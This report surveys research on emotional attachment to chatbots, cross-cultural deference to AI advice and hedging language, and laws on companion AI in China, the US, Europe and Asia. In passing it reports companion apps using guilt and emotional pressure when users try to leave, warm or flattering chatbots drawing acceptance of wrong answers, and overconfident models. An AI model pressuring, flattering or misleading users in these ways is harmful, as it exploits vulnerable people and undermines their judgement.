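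*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first 48 hours, over 90% of them from X. Posts counted as showing attachment if they depicted GPT-4o as a person, such as a trusted partner or an only friend, or expressed hurt at losing a particular personality. 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English posts showed attachment. English speakers more often posted jokes, insults or criticism of the company. Naito links the difference to interdependent and independent models of the self, but did not measure either in the people who posted.

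Chance probably doesn't explain a gap of 40 points, even with so few posts. The coding is more open to question. Naito and a language model sorted the posts separately, and Naito settled the 27 disagreements. Ambiguous posts went into the category with the stronger emotional tone, and because these were more common in Japanese, the rule would have raised the Japanese figure. It probably did not create the gap, since the Japanese share would still be 61% even if as many as 13 posts had been wrongly counted as attachment.

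The bigger problem is that the percentages are shares of posts, not of users. Suppose that 30 people in each language mourned GPT-4o in public, and that another 8 Japanese speakers and 49 English speakers posted jokes and complaints. The shares of mourning would be 79% in Japanese and 38% in English, although the same number of people mourned in each. Naito does not say how the 150 posts were chosen from all those that matched the search, and the English posts could have come from many countries. The sample supports the claim that grief made up a larger share of the Japanese posts Naito found on X in those two days than of the English ones, but it cannot show that Japanese users were more attached.

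Lai (2026), in *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human*, studied a larger sample of 1,482 English posts that carried the #Keep4o hashtag over nine days. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few frequent posters may have shaped the totals. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. Some people were losing a tool they had spent months learning to use. One user, whose companion existed for them only in that model, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

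Lai's figure for attachment in English is 11 percentage points lower than Naito's, even though Lai collected only posts with the protest hashtag, where attachment should be more common. Percentages for the same event in the same language evidently vary considerably with which posts researchers collect and what they count. Lai's sample has no Japanese posts, so it cannot confirm or refute the contrast between the languages.

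In Lai's study, posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (28% versus 15%), but the difference in how often they mentioned friendship or grief could have been due to chance. Among the 31 posts with the most forceful language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made claims about rights. Many protesters, including some who loved the product, evidently wanted a say over it, which is consistent with Ge and colleagues' theory.

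### Companions on Reddit and RedNote

*ExpressionCueLens* (Ng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares about 3,500 posts by companion users on Reddit and on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote. In these posts, people recount conversations in which a chatbot comforts them, bargains with them or sets limits. The researchers, partly using a language model, sorted the ways the posts made chatbots sound human into ten categories. RedNote users wrote more about vulnerability and emotion, while Reddit users more often gave the chatbot a body or a place in time.

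That could reflect a difference between Chinese and mostly Western users, or between two websites. RedNote's conventions encourage detailed first-person accounts of everyday feelings, and its users are mainly young and urban. People may therefore write more emotionally there about many subjects, not only chatbots. Ng and colleagues attribute the pattern to both cultural and platform norms but do not separate their effects.

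An earlier study, *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024), compared posts on Twitter and Weibo, a Chinese social network. Posts about social exchanges with a conversational agent, such as joking or playing a word game with it, made up 16.8% of the Chinese sample and 3.7% of the American one. This matches Folk and colleagues' finding that Chinese people are more open to a chatbot's company. But the differences in all three comparisons could share a cause other than culture, because Chinese companies have offered sociable chatbots for longer and to more people.

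### Who turns to a chatbot for comfort

Surveys of use have produced different results from studies of expectations. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) asked 4,641 people in seven countries whether and why they used AI for emotional support. Enthusiasm and use were high in Britain and the United States. Socioeconomic status was the strongest predictor of use, with better-off people more likely to turn to AI. People who were aged 25 to 44, married or religious were also more likely to do so. These findings do not fit the view of companion users as young and isolated.

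A YouGov survey of nearly 10,000 people in the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, Indonesia and Hong Kong seems to contradict this. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* reports "a profound ideological split between Western and Asian markets", with Asians seemingly more accepting. But YouGov asked about sex and romance with machines ranging from chatbots to sex dolls. People may accept that others have such relationships without wanting one, and they may confide in a chatbot every night without thinking of it as a relationship. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, nearly half of the users who did not name companionship as their main purpose had had at least one companionship conversation.

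Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) reports that nearly half of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 surveyed in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. About 51% found it easy to talk to a chatbot about mental health and personal problems, compared with 37% for psychologists and 68% for friends. Part of the appeal may be that chatbots cost little and have no waiting list. If so, differences in health services could explain differences between countries better than attitudes do.

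Some widely quoted global figures cannot be used to compare countries. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveyed about 1,058 people in 70 countries, an average of 15 per country, and found that 42.8% used AI for emotional support or personal issues at least weekly. Its later *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which draws on more than 6,000 people, puts monthly use at two-thirds, again for all the countries combined.

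### What companionship does to people

Evidence about whether chatbot use is harmful comes mostly from studies within one country or of unspecified users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes the findings on companions as mixed. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, or find no measurable effect. People who are already vulnerable also tend to use AI more, so loneliness may lead to heavy use rather than the reverse.

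*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Of these, 155 finished. The two groups did not differ detectably in loneliness, social health or how they felt the activity affected their relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the study could easily have missed any difference smaller than about *d* = 0.45. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two, but not after three.

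How people saw the chatbot mattered more than whether they had one. Those who most wanted company at the start were more likely to see Replika as humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), but lonelier people were no more likely to do so. The more humanlike people found it, the more they said it had affected their relationships with family and friends (0.52), and the better they said the effect was (0.71 by the last day). However, their scores on a separate social health questionnaire were not linked to how humanlike they found it.

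The questionnaire may have been too blunt to detect real improvements, or people who saw a friend in Replika may have credited it with benefits it had not brought. In the second case, they might be just as slow to notice harm. The researchers did not assign anyone to see the chatbot as human, so a liking for Replika could explain both the perception and the reported benefit. Folk and colleagues found that the same trait, anthropomorphism, explained part of the difference between countries in expected enjoyment. If both findings hold, people in countries where anthropomorphism is more common should also feel that chatbots affect them more, but Guingrich and Graziano did not compare countries.

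### Whether attached users notice dependence

People open to a bond with AI could be less alert to emotional dependence, because they see little wrong with it, or more alert, because they have felt drawn to such a bond themselves. Evidence about individuals leans towards their being more alert. In Anthropic's interviews, people who valued AI for emotional support also raised the danger of dependence about three times as often as would be expected by chance. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* was sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". The study also found that users who were used to a companion's attention were hurt when its behaviour changed, which resembles the reaction to the loss of GPT-4o.

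*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that those who called themselves dependent on AI chatbots were also more positive about them. Few used chatbots for companionship, so they mostly depended on them for everyday uses. Their own judgements of whether they were dependent did not match some existing measures, particularly those based on time spent. Limiting one's hours, as Yurina Noguchi did, may therefore not prevent dependence, since a person can depend heavily on short conversations.

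Users can also distrust an AI companion without being alert to the risk of attachment, since they may doubt its facts, or the company that runs it, and still need to talk to it. In Britain, four in five people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion, but only one in four users trusted theirs "completely" or "quite a bit", according to Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025).

Comparisons between countries suggest the opposite of what the interviews do. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* surveyed nearly 2,850 adolescents.

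| | Brazil | United States | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots daily | 46% | 36% | 20% |
| Say chatbots are moderately or very important in their daily lives | 70% | 38% | 30% |
| Say AI has a positive impact on young people | 68% | 43% | 39% |

Of the three countries, Brazil has the teenagers who use chatbots most and see the least to worry about. This agrees with the six-country experiment, in which Brazilians responded warmly to humanlike design. But the teenagers were asked about AI's impact in general, and one who thinks AI is good for young people may still know that a friend is hooked. Brazilian adults do worry about AI. In Pew's survey, they were about as concerned as Americans. A pattern across three countries is also weak evidence about individuals, since the heaviest users within Brazil could be the most worried.

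China's rules on humanlike AI services, in force since July 2026, forbid providers from inducing emotional dependence. Several companies restricted or withdrew users' companions before the rules took effect. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 RedNote posts about these changes, with more than 3,400 comments and replies. Many users rejected the idea that their attachment was an unhealthy dependency. Some said they had turned to AI because they had no other support, and that taking it away left them with less.

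The same users did not object to every safeguard. Some proposed stronger protection for minors, reminders of time spent and limits on particular functions, and one would have accepted identity checks or reasonable charges if existing relationships could continue. They also took precautions against losing their companions. They exported conversation histories, rebuilt companions on other services or on their own computers, and taught strangers how to do it. These users had thought hard about what could go wrong, but their precautions made it easier to go on depending on the chatbot.

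Yuan and colleagues read only what people chose to post, and 31 of the 120 posts they selected had disappeared before they could collect the discussions. People who were quietly relieved to lose a companion are unlikely to appear in the sample. The study therefore shows that people can be attached to a chatbot and also support safeguards, but not how often this happens.

Researchers would need to ask people in several countries the same questions about bonding and dependence, and record what those people do, to find out whether a more open country is a less guarded one. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment that measured attachment by behavior. Participants who had talked to an AI for weeks learned that its servers would be shut down, and could either say goodbye to it or leave at once. Recording who says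 goodbye in Brazil, China, Japan and the United States, and who has limited their own use, would test this more directly than a survey of how people feel about chatbots.

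## Deference to AI advice across languages and countries, 2025 to 2026

People can defer to an AI without being attached to it. Steven Schwartz treated ChatGPT as a search engine and still cited cases it had invented. Deference is also easier to measure than attachment, because researchers can give people correct or incorrect advice and record how they respond.

In most experiments on deference to AI advice, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or changes their own. In others, the AI's answer appears with the question, and the participant accepts it or checks it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and argue that questionnaires about trust cannot replace experiments, since people who have no choice may rely on an AI they distrust.

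Counting how often people agree with the AI isn't enough either, for the same reason that counting overrides is a poor measure of oversight. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. One person accepts all 100 answers, including the 20 wrong ones. Another accepts only 5 of the wrong answers but also rejects 5 of the right ones. Rejecting correct advice is called *under-reliance*, and an experiment has to count it separately from over-reliance.

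### Confident and hedged answers

An AI can help people decide when to check its answers by showing how sure it is. A reader has more reason to check "I think it's Tarawa" than "It's definitely Tarawa". But Japanese speakers routinely soften statements with "I think" or "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers more often use expressions of certainty. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether these habits affect reliance on AI.

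The researchers first put 7,494 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Chatbots rarely express doubt unless asked, so each prompt contained ten sample answers, half confident and half uncertain. Three people per language then rated the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong. Weak phrases made up 59% in Japanese and 4% in English, while strong phrases made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. GPT-4o's wording therefore reflected each language's habits of expressing certainty.

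Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers with strong phrases were wrong 11% of the time in English, 15% in German and Japanese, 16% in French and 18% in Mandarin.

Finally, they recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of English and French, English and German, and English and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models hardly ever hedged in it. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. Each question came with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and the person chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves.

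People relied on Japanese phrases more than on English ones at every level of certainty. Rathi and colleagues suggest that hedges are so common in Japanese that readers no longer take them as a sign of doubt. People relied on French phrases about as much as on English ones, and slightly less on strong German phrases.

### How discounting can cancel out hedging

All else equal, people should accept fewer mistakes from an AI that hedges more often, but how readers respond to hedging can cancel this effect. In an invented example, an AI gives 100 wrong answers in each language. Readers in every language accept 70% of the confident ones, and English readers accept 20% of the hedged ones.

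| | English | Japanese, if readers heed hedges as in English | Japanese, if readers accept 60% of hedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong answers | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Accepted by readers | 63 | 35 | 35 |
| Hedged wrong answers | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Accepted by readers | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| All wrong answers accepted | 65 | 45 | 65 |

The AI hedges five times as often in Japanese, but Japanese readers who discount its hedges accept as many errors as English readers do.

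Rathi and colleagues define *over-reliance risk* as the share of confident answers that are wrong multiplied by the share of confident answers that people rely on. These are their figures for GPT-4o.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Confident answers people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
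| Over-reliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The risk in Japanese was a little over 1.5 times the risk in English. With the smaller Llama model, it was more than twice as high (55% in Japanese, 25% in English).

This measure covers only confident answers and leaves out how often an AI is confident, so it does not show whether discounting cancels out hedging. GPT-4o used strong phrases in 42% of its English answers, so English readers would accept a confident error in about 3.1% of all answers (42% of 7.5%). In Japanese, the share was at most 41%, because 59% were weak. If it was below about 27%, Japanese readers would accept fewer confident errors than English readers, although they would also accept some hedged errors.

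The measure also combines error rates from exam questions with reliance rates from geography trivia. The English reliance rate is an average across all three bilingual groups, so the table does not compare the same people in Japanese and English. The separate comparison of each person's reliance in their two languages is better evidence that Japanese phrasing leads people to rely on an answer more.

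### Newer tests

Those models date from 2024, and companies have since released much better ones, so the error rates are out of date. Readers' habits probably change more slowly. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, used GPT-5 mini to write answers in seven languages with varying degrees of confidence. Seven to ten native speakers of each language then estimated how likely the AI seemed to think each answer was correct.

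Japanese readers saw less certainty in the most confident phrases than readers of the other six languages. They did not see significantly more certainty than English readers at any level, though one might expect them to if they were discounting hedges. Their tendency to avoid the ends of a scale could have lowered their ratings of confident phrases, and there were only nine Japanese readers. But the two studies may not conflict. Terranova and colleagues asked what the AI seemed to believe, not what the reader would do, and a reader may notice the doubt and still not look up the answer.

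Terranova and colleagues also tested whether the confidence expressed by 23 small and medium-sized models matched how often they were right. The match was better in English than in every other language except French, where the difference was not significant. Users of other languages may therefore have less reliable cues about when to check an answer. Percentages matched accuracy even less well than words did, so asking the AI for a percentage would not solve the problem.

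Language habits like these can produce a national gap in deference that has nothing to do with seeing AI as a companion. Rathi and colleagues' bilingual participants presumably had much the same beliefs about AI in both halves of the test, yet how much they relied on it changed with the language. A researcher who compared Japanese users in Japanese with American users in English might find that the Japanese accepted doubtful answers more often, and attribute this to animism or fondness for robots when language could explain it. Testing bilingual people in both languages can separate the effect of language from that of nationality, though bilingual volunteers may not behave like people who speak only Japanese.

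### Who accepts the draft

Among people in the email experiment described earlier who asked for the AI's draft both times it was available, Americans kept slightly more of its text than Japanese participants did. But *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* reports that 97% of the Japanese participants asked both times, compared with 64% of the Americans. If people who declined a draft are counted as using no AI text, the comparison reverses, and about 86% of the average Japanese email came from the AI, against 60% to 70% of the average American one.

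Americans who never asked for a draft mostly said that they wanted to sound like themselves or doubted the quality of AI writing. The researchers suggest that Americans' greater concern about AI, as measured by Pew, may explain the gap. The task may also matter, because a ready-made draft may have saved the Japanese more work. Every email asked a boss for a favour, disagreed with the boss or refused a task, and when writing without AI, the Japanese used more apologies and polite requests than the Americans.

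The drafts changed how people in both countries wrote, especially when the style was foreign to them. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words. Japanese participants who received a direct draft used 3.7 fewer markers than they had without AI, and Americans who received an indirect draft used 4.9 more. When the draft suited their culture, the change was about half a marker or less. Some shift toward the draft's style was nearly inevitable because people kept roughly nine-tenths of the text, but it shows that they seldom rewrote a draft to restore their own style.

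### The values in the advice

Adopting an AI's view of how to live may matter more than adopting its writing style. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users in ten countries. The dilemmas included whether to accept an arranged marriage, move abroad as the eldest child, or challenge a manager. Two other AI models rated the 840 answers from 1 (most collectivist, putting family, community or authority first) to 5 (most individualist). The researcher then subtracted a score for local opinion, taken from the World Values Survey.

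The assistants' advice was more individualist than local opinion by 0.76 points on average. The gap was widest in Nigeria (1.85), followed by India (0.82). Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than local opinion, by 0.43 points. By topic, the gap was widest on whether a woman should continue her career after marriage (1.85). On challenging a manager, the assistants were slightly more deferential than local people (by 0.26 points).

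Part of the pattern between countries would appear even if the models gave identical advice everywhere, because the advice is compared with local opinion. It would look most individualist in Nigeria and India, where opinion is most collectivist, and least individualist in Japan, where opinion is most individualist. The researcher concludes that the models' advice reflects outdated stereotypes of Japan, but the gap alone cannot prove this. The size of the gaps also depends on whether a 4 from an AI judge means the same as a 4 in a survey. The two judges' ratings correlated at only 0.58.

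Naming the user's country generally made the assistants' advice more collectivist. Asking in the local language instead of English made Claude's advice even more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, but made no clear difference to GPT-5.4's. People with the same problem may therefore get different advice depending on the language they use.

Advice that departs from local opinion is not necessarily bad. A Nigerian woman who asks whether to keep her job may not share the majority's view, and may be asking a chatbot for that reason. Such questions also have no agreed correct answers, so researchers cannot count over-reliance as they would with trivia. The danger is that people adopt the priorities in an assistant's advice without noticing them. Yurina Noguchi's decision to end her engagement on ChatGPT's advice was a choice of this kind. The researcher measured only the advice, not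 whether anyone would follow it.

### Respect for authority

If people who are used to obeying authority also obey machines, deference to AI should be greater in more hierarchical societies. The nearest recent test is *Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making* (2026), in which 172 managers in seven countries responded to imaginary business decisions that came with AI advice. The study compared countries by *cultural tightness*, meaning how strict a society's norms are and how little it tolerates people who break them. Managers in tighter cultures relied more on the AI, and their reliance rose further when the government endorsed AI.

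The second result suggests that some deference to AI is deference to whoever approves of it. It also fits the idea that people in tighter cultures follow rules set from above. But there were only about 25 managers in each of the seven countries, and only seven values of tightness to compare. Differences in wealth, or in how widely companies already use AI, could produce the same pattern. Managers may also respond differently when their own company's money is at stake.

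Respect for authority could also reduce deference to AI, if people think authority belongs to human experts. *From OECD to India* compared participants from India with participants from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The Indian participants trusted human experts more than AI. The OECD participants, supposedly the more sceptical group, considered AI more capable than humans but humans more morally trustworthy and responsible. People who trust human experts over AI may still rely on it for writing, however. In the experiment with descriptions of an AI's values, Indians took far more of their writing from the AI than Americans did.

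People's knowledge may affect their deference to AI as much as their respect for authority does. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* reports that, among 1,921 people in 20 countries, those with a better grasp of statistics trusted algorithms less when the stakes were high, but more when the stakes were low and the algorithm was familiar. A careful user would do the same. The finding suggests that differences in education could produce national differences in deference. It also fits Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, in which people with a little experience of AI followed it most.

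### Do people defer more to a tool?

Seeing AI as a tool could make people more or less likely to defer to it. People rarely check a calculator's answers, so those who think of a chatbot the same way may not check its answers either. But people may also find it easier to reject a tool's answer than a friend's.

The evidence that a tool framing encourages deference is weak. Chen and colleagues' video presenting AI as a tool raised trust in AI, compared with their video presenting it as a companion, but did not make people follow the AI's answers more often. Horowitz and Kahn told some people that their AI had been extensively tested and others that it was still in testing. The first description raised the share of people who changed their answers by only 1.7 percentage points.

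People's existing attitudes to AI may affect deference more than how a particular AI is described. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. People corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes if they viewed AI favourably or if corrections took extra effort. The effect of effort is unrelated to whether people see AI as a tool or companion, and it could differ between countries just because work is organised differently.

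Some evidence suggests that a friendlier AI encourages deference. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot that got about half of them wrong. Some used a version instructed to be warm and friendly, with emojis, and the rest used a neutral version. Everyone could search the web or consult another AI. People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often, but they did not get significantly fewer questions right. Whether people checked depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and some always checked while others never did.

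Trusting an AI as a tool can also make it more persuasive. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) reports experiments in which some people discussed politics with a chatbot presented as Chinese. Those who trusted it to work well changed their views more, while those who trusted it as they would a person changed theirs less. The researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the results and call it tentative. In the ten-country experiments with GPT-4o, making the chatbot more humanlike did not lead people to stake more money on it.

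In *The Decision to Verify*, chatbot users caught more errors on questions they expected to be difficult for the chatbot. Users who rated the difficulty one standard deviation higher had about 2.5 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong, but about 80% lower odds when it was right, because they also rejected good answers. Knowing more about chatbots and AI raised the odds of a correct answer by about half when the chatbot was wrong and made no detectable difference when it was right.

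## Rules on companion AI and human control, 2023 to 2026

Governments, as well as users, guard against the failures of AI. They can require all chatbot companies to warn people about dependence, or require all employers that screen applicants with software to put a person in charge of it. Such laws are evidence of which dangers lawmakers took seriously enough to act on. They are weaker evidence of what the public fears, because lobbying, court rulings and older legislation also affect what a country passes.

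### Which services China's rules cover

China has the most detailed rules on AI companions. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has published a full translation.

The rules cover services that use AI to imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer the public "sustained emotional interaction", as translated in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). This includes emotional care, companionship and support. The rules exclude customer service, factual question answering, work assistance, education and scientific research, unless they involve sustained emotional interaction.

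Chinese law therefore distinguishes tools from companions by what a service does, not by what its maker calls it. A work assistant that also keeps up a friendship with its user could fall under the rules. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), the lawyers Duan, Wang and colleagues introduce the regulators' concerns by asking what worries them once AI is no longer just a tool and starts to keep people company.

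The December draft had no list of exclusions and did not require the interaction to be sustained. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, pointed out that the draft's definition could cover nearly every public chatbot. They also described a narrower test proposed by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing. A dialogue would count as emotional interaction if the AI did two of three things: actively recognised emotions, let the results affect its replies, and used a structured empathetic style. Even this test would cover an assistant that notices a user's frustration and softens its reply.

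### What Chinese providers must do

Providers may not pander to users to the point where users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. They also may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. If a provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it must remind the user prominently, for instance in a pop-up, that the conversation is AI-generated. Providers must also remind every user about the time after each two hours of continuous use. This reminder does not end the session. The final wording is milder than the draft's, which required providers to remind people to pause.

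When a user asks to leave, the service must stop at once. Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, connects this requirement to a Harvard Business School study that found companion apps using guilt and other emotional pressure when users said goodbye. Xin's paper, *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value Embedding and Procedural Defence"), compares Chinese and American rules.

The two-hour reminder could easily miss people who depend on short conversations, such as someone who turns to a companion for ten minutes before every difficult decision.

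Providers must ask users to register their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If a user shows extreme emotions, the AI must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If a user is clearly in danger of suicide or self-harm, or is suffering a serious financial loss, the provider must step in and promptly notify the contact. The draft would also have required a human employee to take over the conversation when a user talked explicitly of suicide, but the final rules do not. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse.

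Minors may not have virtual partners, virtual relatives or other intimate virtual relationships. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other service the rules cover. Providers must also offer a mode for minors in which parents can receive safety alerts, block particular characters and limit spending. The final version is stricter than the draft, which would have allowed companionship services for minors whose guardians agreed.

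The final version is looser than the draft on services for older people. Regulators dropped a ban on services that imitate an elderly user's relatives, and they encourage companies to develop companionship for the elderly. Beijing Review's *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who values an assistant that does not lose patience when she repeats a question. She also asks it whether she can safely take her blood pressure medication with cold medicine. A reminder that she is talking to a machine would not help her judge the answer. The companion rules leave health services to the departments that already regulate them. Otherwise, they address bad advice mainly where a provider manipulates users into unreasonable decisions.

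A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to twice that if someone's life or health is harmed. These fines are small for a large technology company. Regulators can also order a provider to suspend its service, which is probably the stronger threat.

### What companies and users have done

Large companies went further than the rules required. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that Tencent removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June, and that ByteDance and Alibaba closed theirs on Doubao and Qianwen on the day the rules took effect. Beijing Review reports that the withdrawn features included customised romantic partners and recreations of people who had died.

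The rules do not ban virtual partners for adults. The companies may have decided that it was simpler to keep general assistants clearly within the legal category of tools than to run the checks that companions need. This would fit ByteDance's decision to give Doubao users three months to move their data to Maoxiang, a sister app, before deleting the data on 15 October. But Sixth Tone attributes the companies' earlier restrictions mainly to sexual content. The AI developer MiniMax removed its companion app Glow from several app stores in 2023 for that reason. Its product manager told Chinese media that 80% of users had suggestive or explicit conversations with their companions. Some of the closures may therefore have had little to do with emotional dependence.

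Other chatbots reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qianwen and began to require identity checks. *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, by the journalist Zhang (2026), describes a woman who said that other people called her melodramatic when she complained of her misfortunes, and that only AI listened. Users who switched apps may be as dependent as before, like the RedNote users who rebuilt their companions elsewhere. The number of closed features measures how companies reacted but doesn't show whether people are less dependent.

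### California and New York

California also separates companions from tools. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. China's final rules, issued six months later, make much the same distinction.

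Operators in California must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must have a procedure for conversations about suicide that includes referral to a crisis line. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also say that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

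The bill was tougher when the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee examined it. That version would have barred operators from encouraging users to engage more or rewarding them at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. It would also have required reminding all users, not only minors, that the chatbot was not human. Xin reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government intervention, and that industry groups fought a requirement for outside audits. Legislators removed both provisions.

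A year later, California went further. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that on 10 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT. The law sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. Legislation from the same month also requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

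New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and to tell every user, at the start and every three hours, that the companion is not human. Violations can cost up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). State assembly member Alex Bores told Gothamist that people may know they are talking to an AI and still start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts this (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*).

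On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law for minors, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists a dozen "unsafe AI companion features". A chatbot may not suggest to minors that it is alive or has human emotions, claim to have a personal relationship with them or to be an authority figure, or give personal opinions. It may not flatter them, ask unprompted about their feelings, or use personal matters they shared with it more than twelve hours earlier.

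New York's law in effect requires chatbots to behave like tools towards anyone under 18. It covers any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, and exempts task bots only if they cannot talk about anything else. Companies may offer the listed features to adults only after checking their age, so adults who have not passed a check would also get a version without them. The ban on claiming authority concerns users' deference to chatbots as much as their attachment to them. Justine Gluck, of the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins.

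### Europe, Japan and South Korea

Italy acted against a companion app before any of these laws existed. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority objected that the app did not verify users' ages and that its promise to improve their mood could endanger children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for breaches including the missing age checks. Italy had no rule against emotional dependence, so the authority relied on data protection law in both cases.

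The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals much more with control. Companies that make high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, must design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The people overseeing a system must also be able to stay aware that they may rely on it too much. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for most such systems. Since August 2026, the Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

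The EU AI Act has no rules specifically for companions, but it bans AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. This could cover a chatbot that takes advantage of lonely users. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a European Commission experiment with biased AI advice on hiring and lending suggests that giving people the right to override a system does not ensure that they use that right well.

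South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and people must supervise high-impact systems, such as those used in health care. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, directs the government to support the research and use of AI. Officials can investigate harmful cases and advise companies, but the Act sets no fines. Neither law includes rules on companionship.

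The table compares the main provisions. "None" means the law has no specific rule, though general laws, such as those on consumer protection, may still apply.

| | Emotional dependence | Self-harm | Minors | Disclosure that it is an AI | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, companion rules (July 2026) | Ban on inducing it; warnings on signs of it; time reminder every two hours | Supportive replies; help; call to emergency contact | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent under 14 | All users | Service must stop when the user asks to leave |
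| California (January 2026, with later additions) | Break reminders and time limits for minors | Crisis referral; alerts to parents | No sexual content; risk assessments and audits | Anyone who might be misled; all known minors | None |
| New York (November 2025 and January 2027) | Reminders meant to interrupt attachment; ban on flattering minors | Crisis referral | Twelve banned features | All users, every three hours | None |
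| Italy, Replika case (2023 to 2025) | Concern for fragile users, under data protection law | None | Fine partly for missing age checks | None | None |
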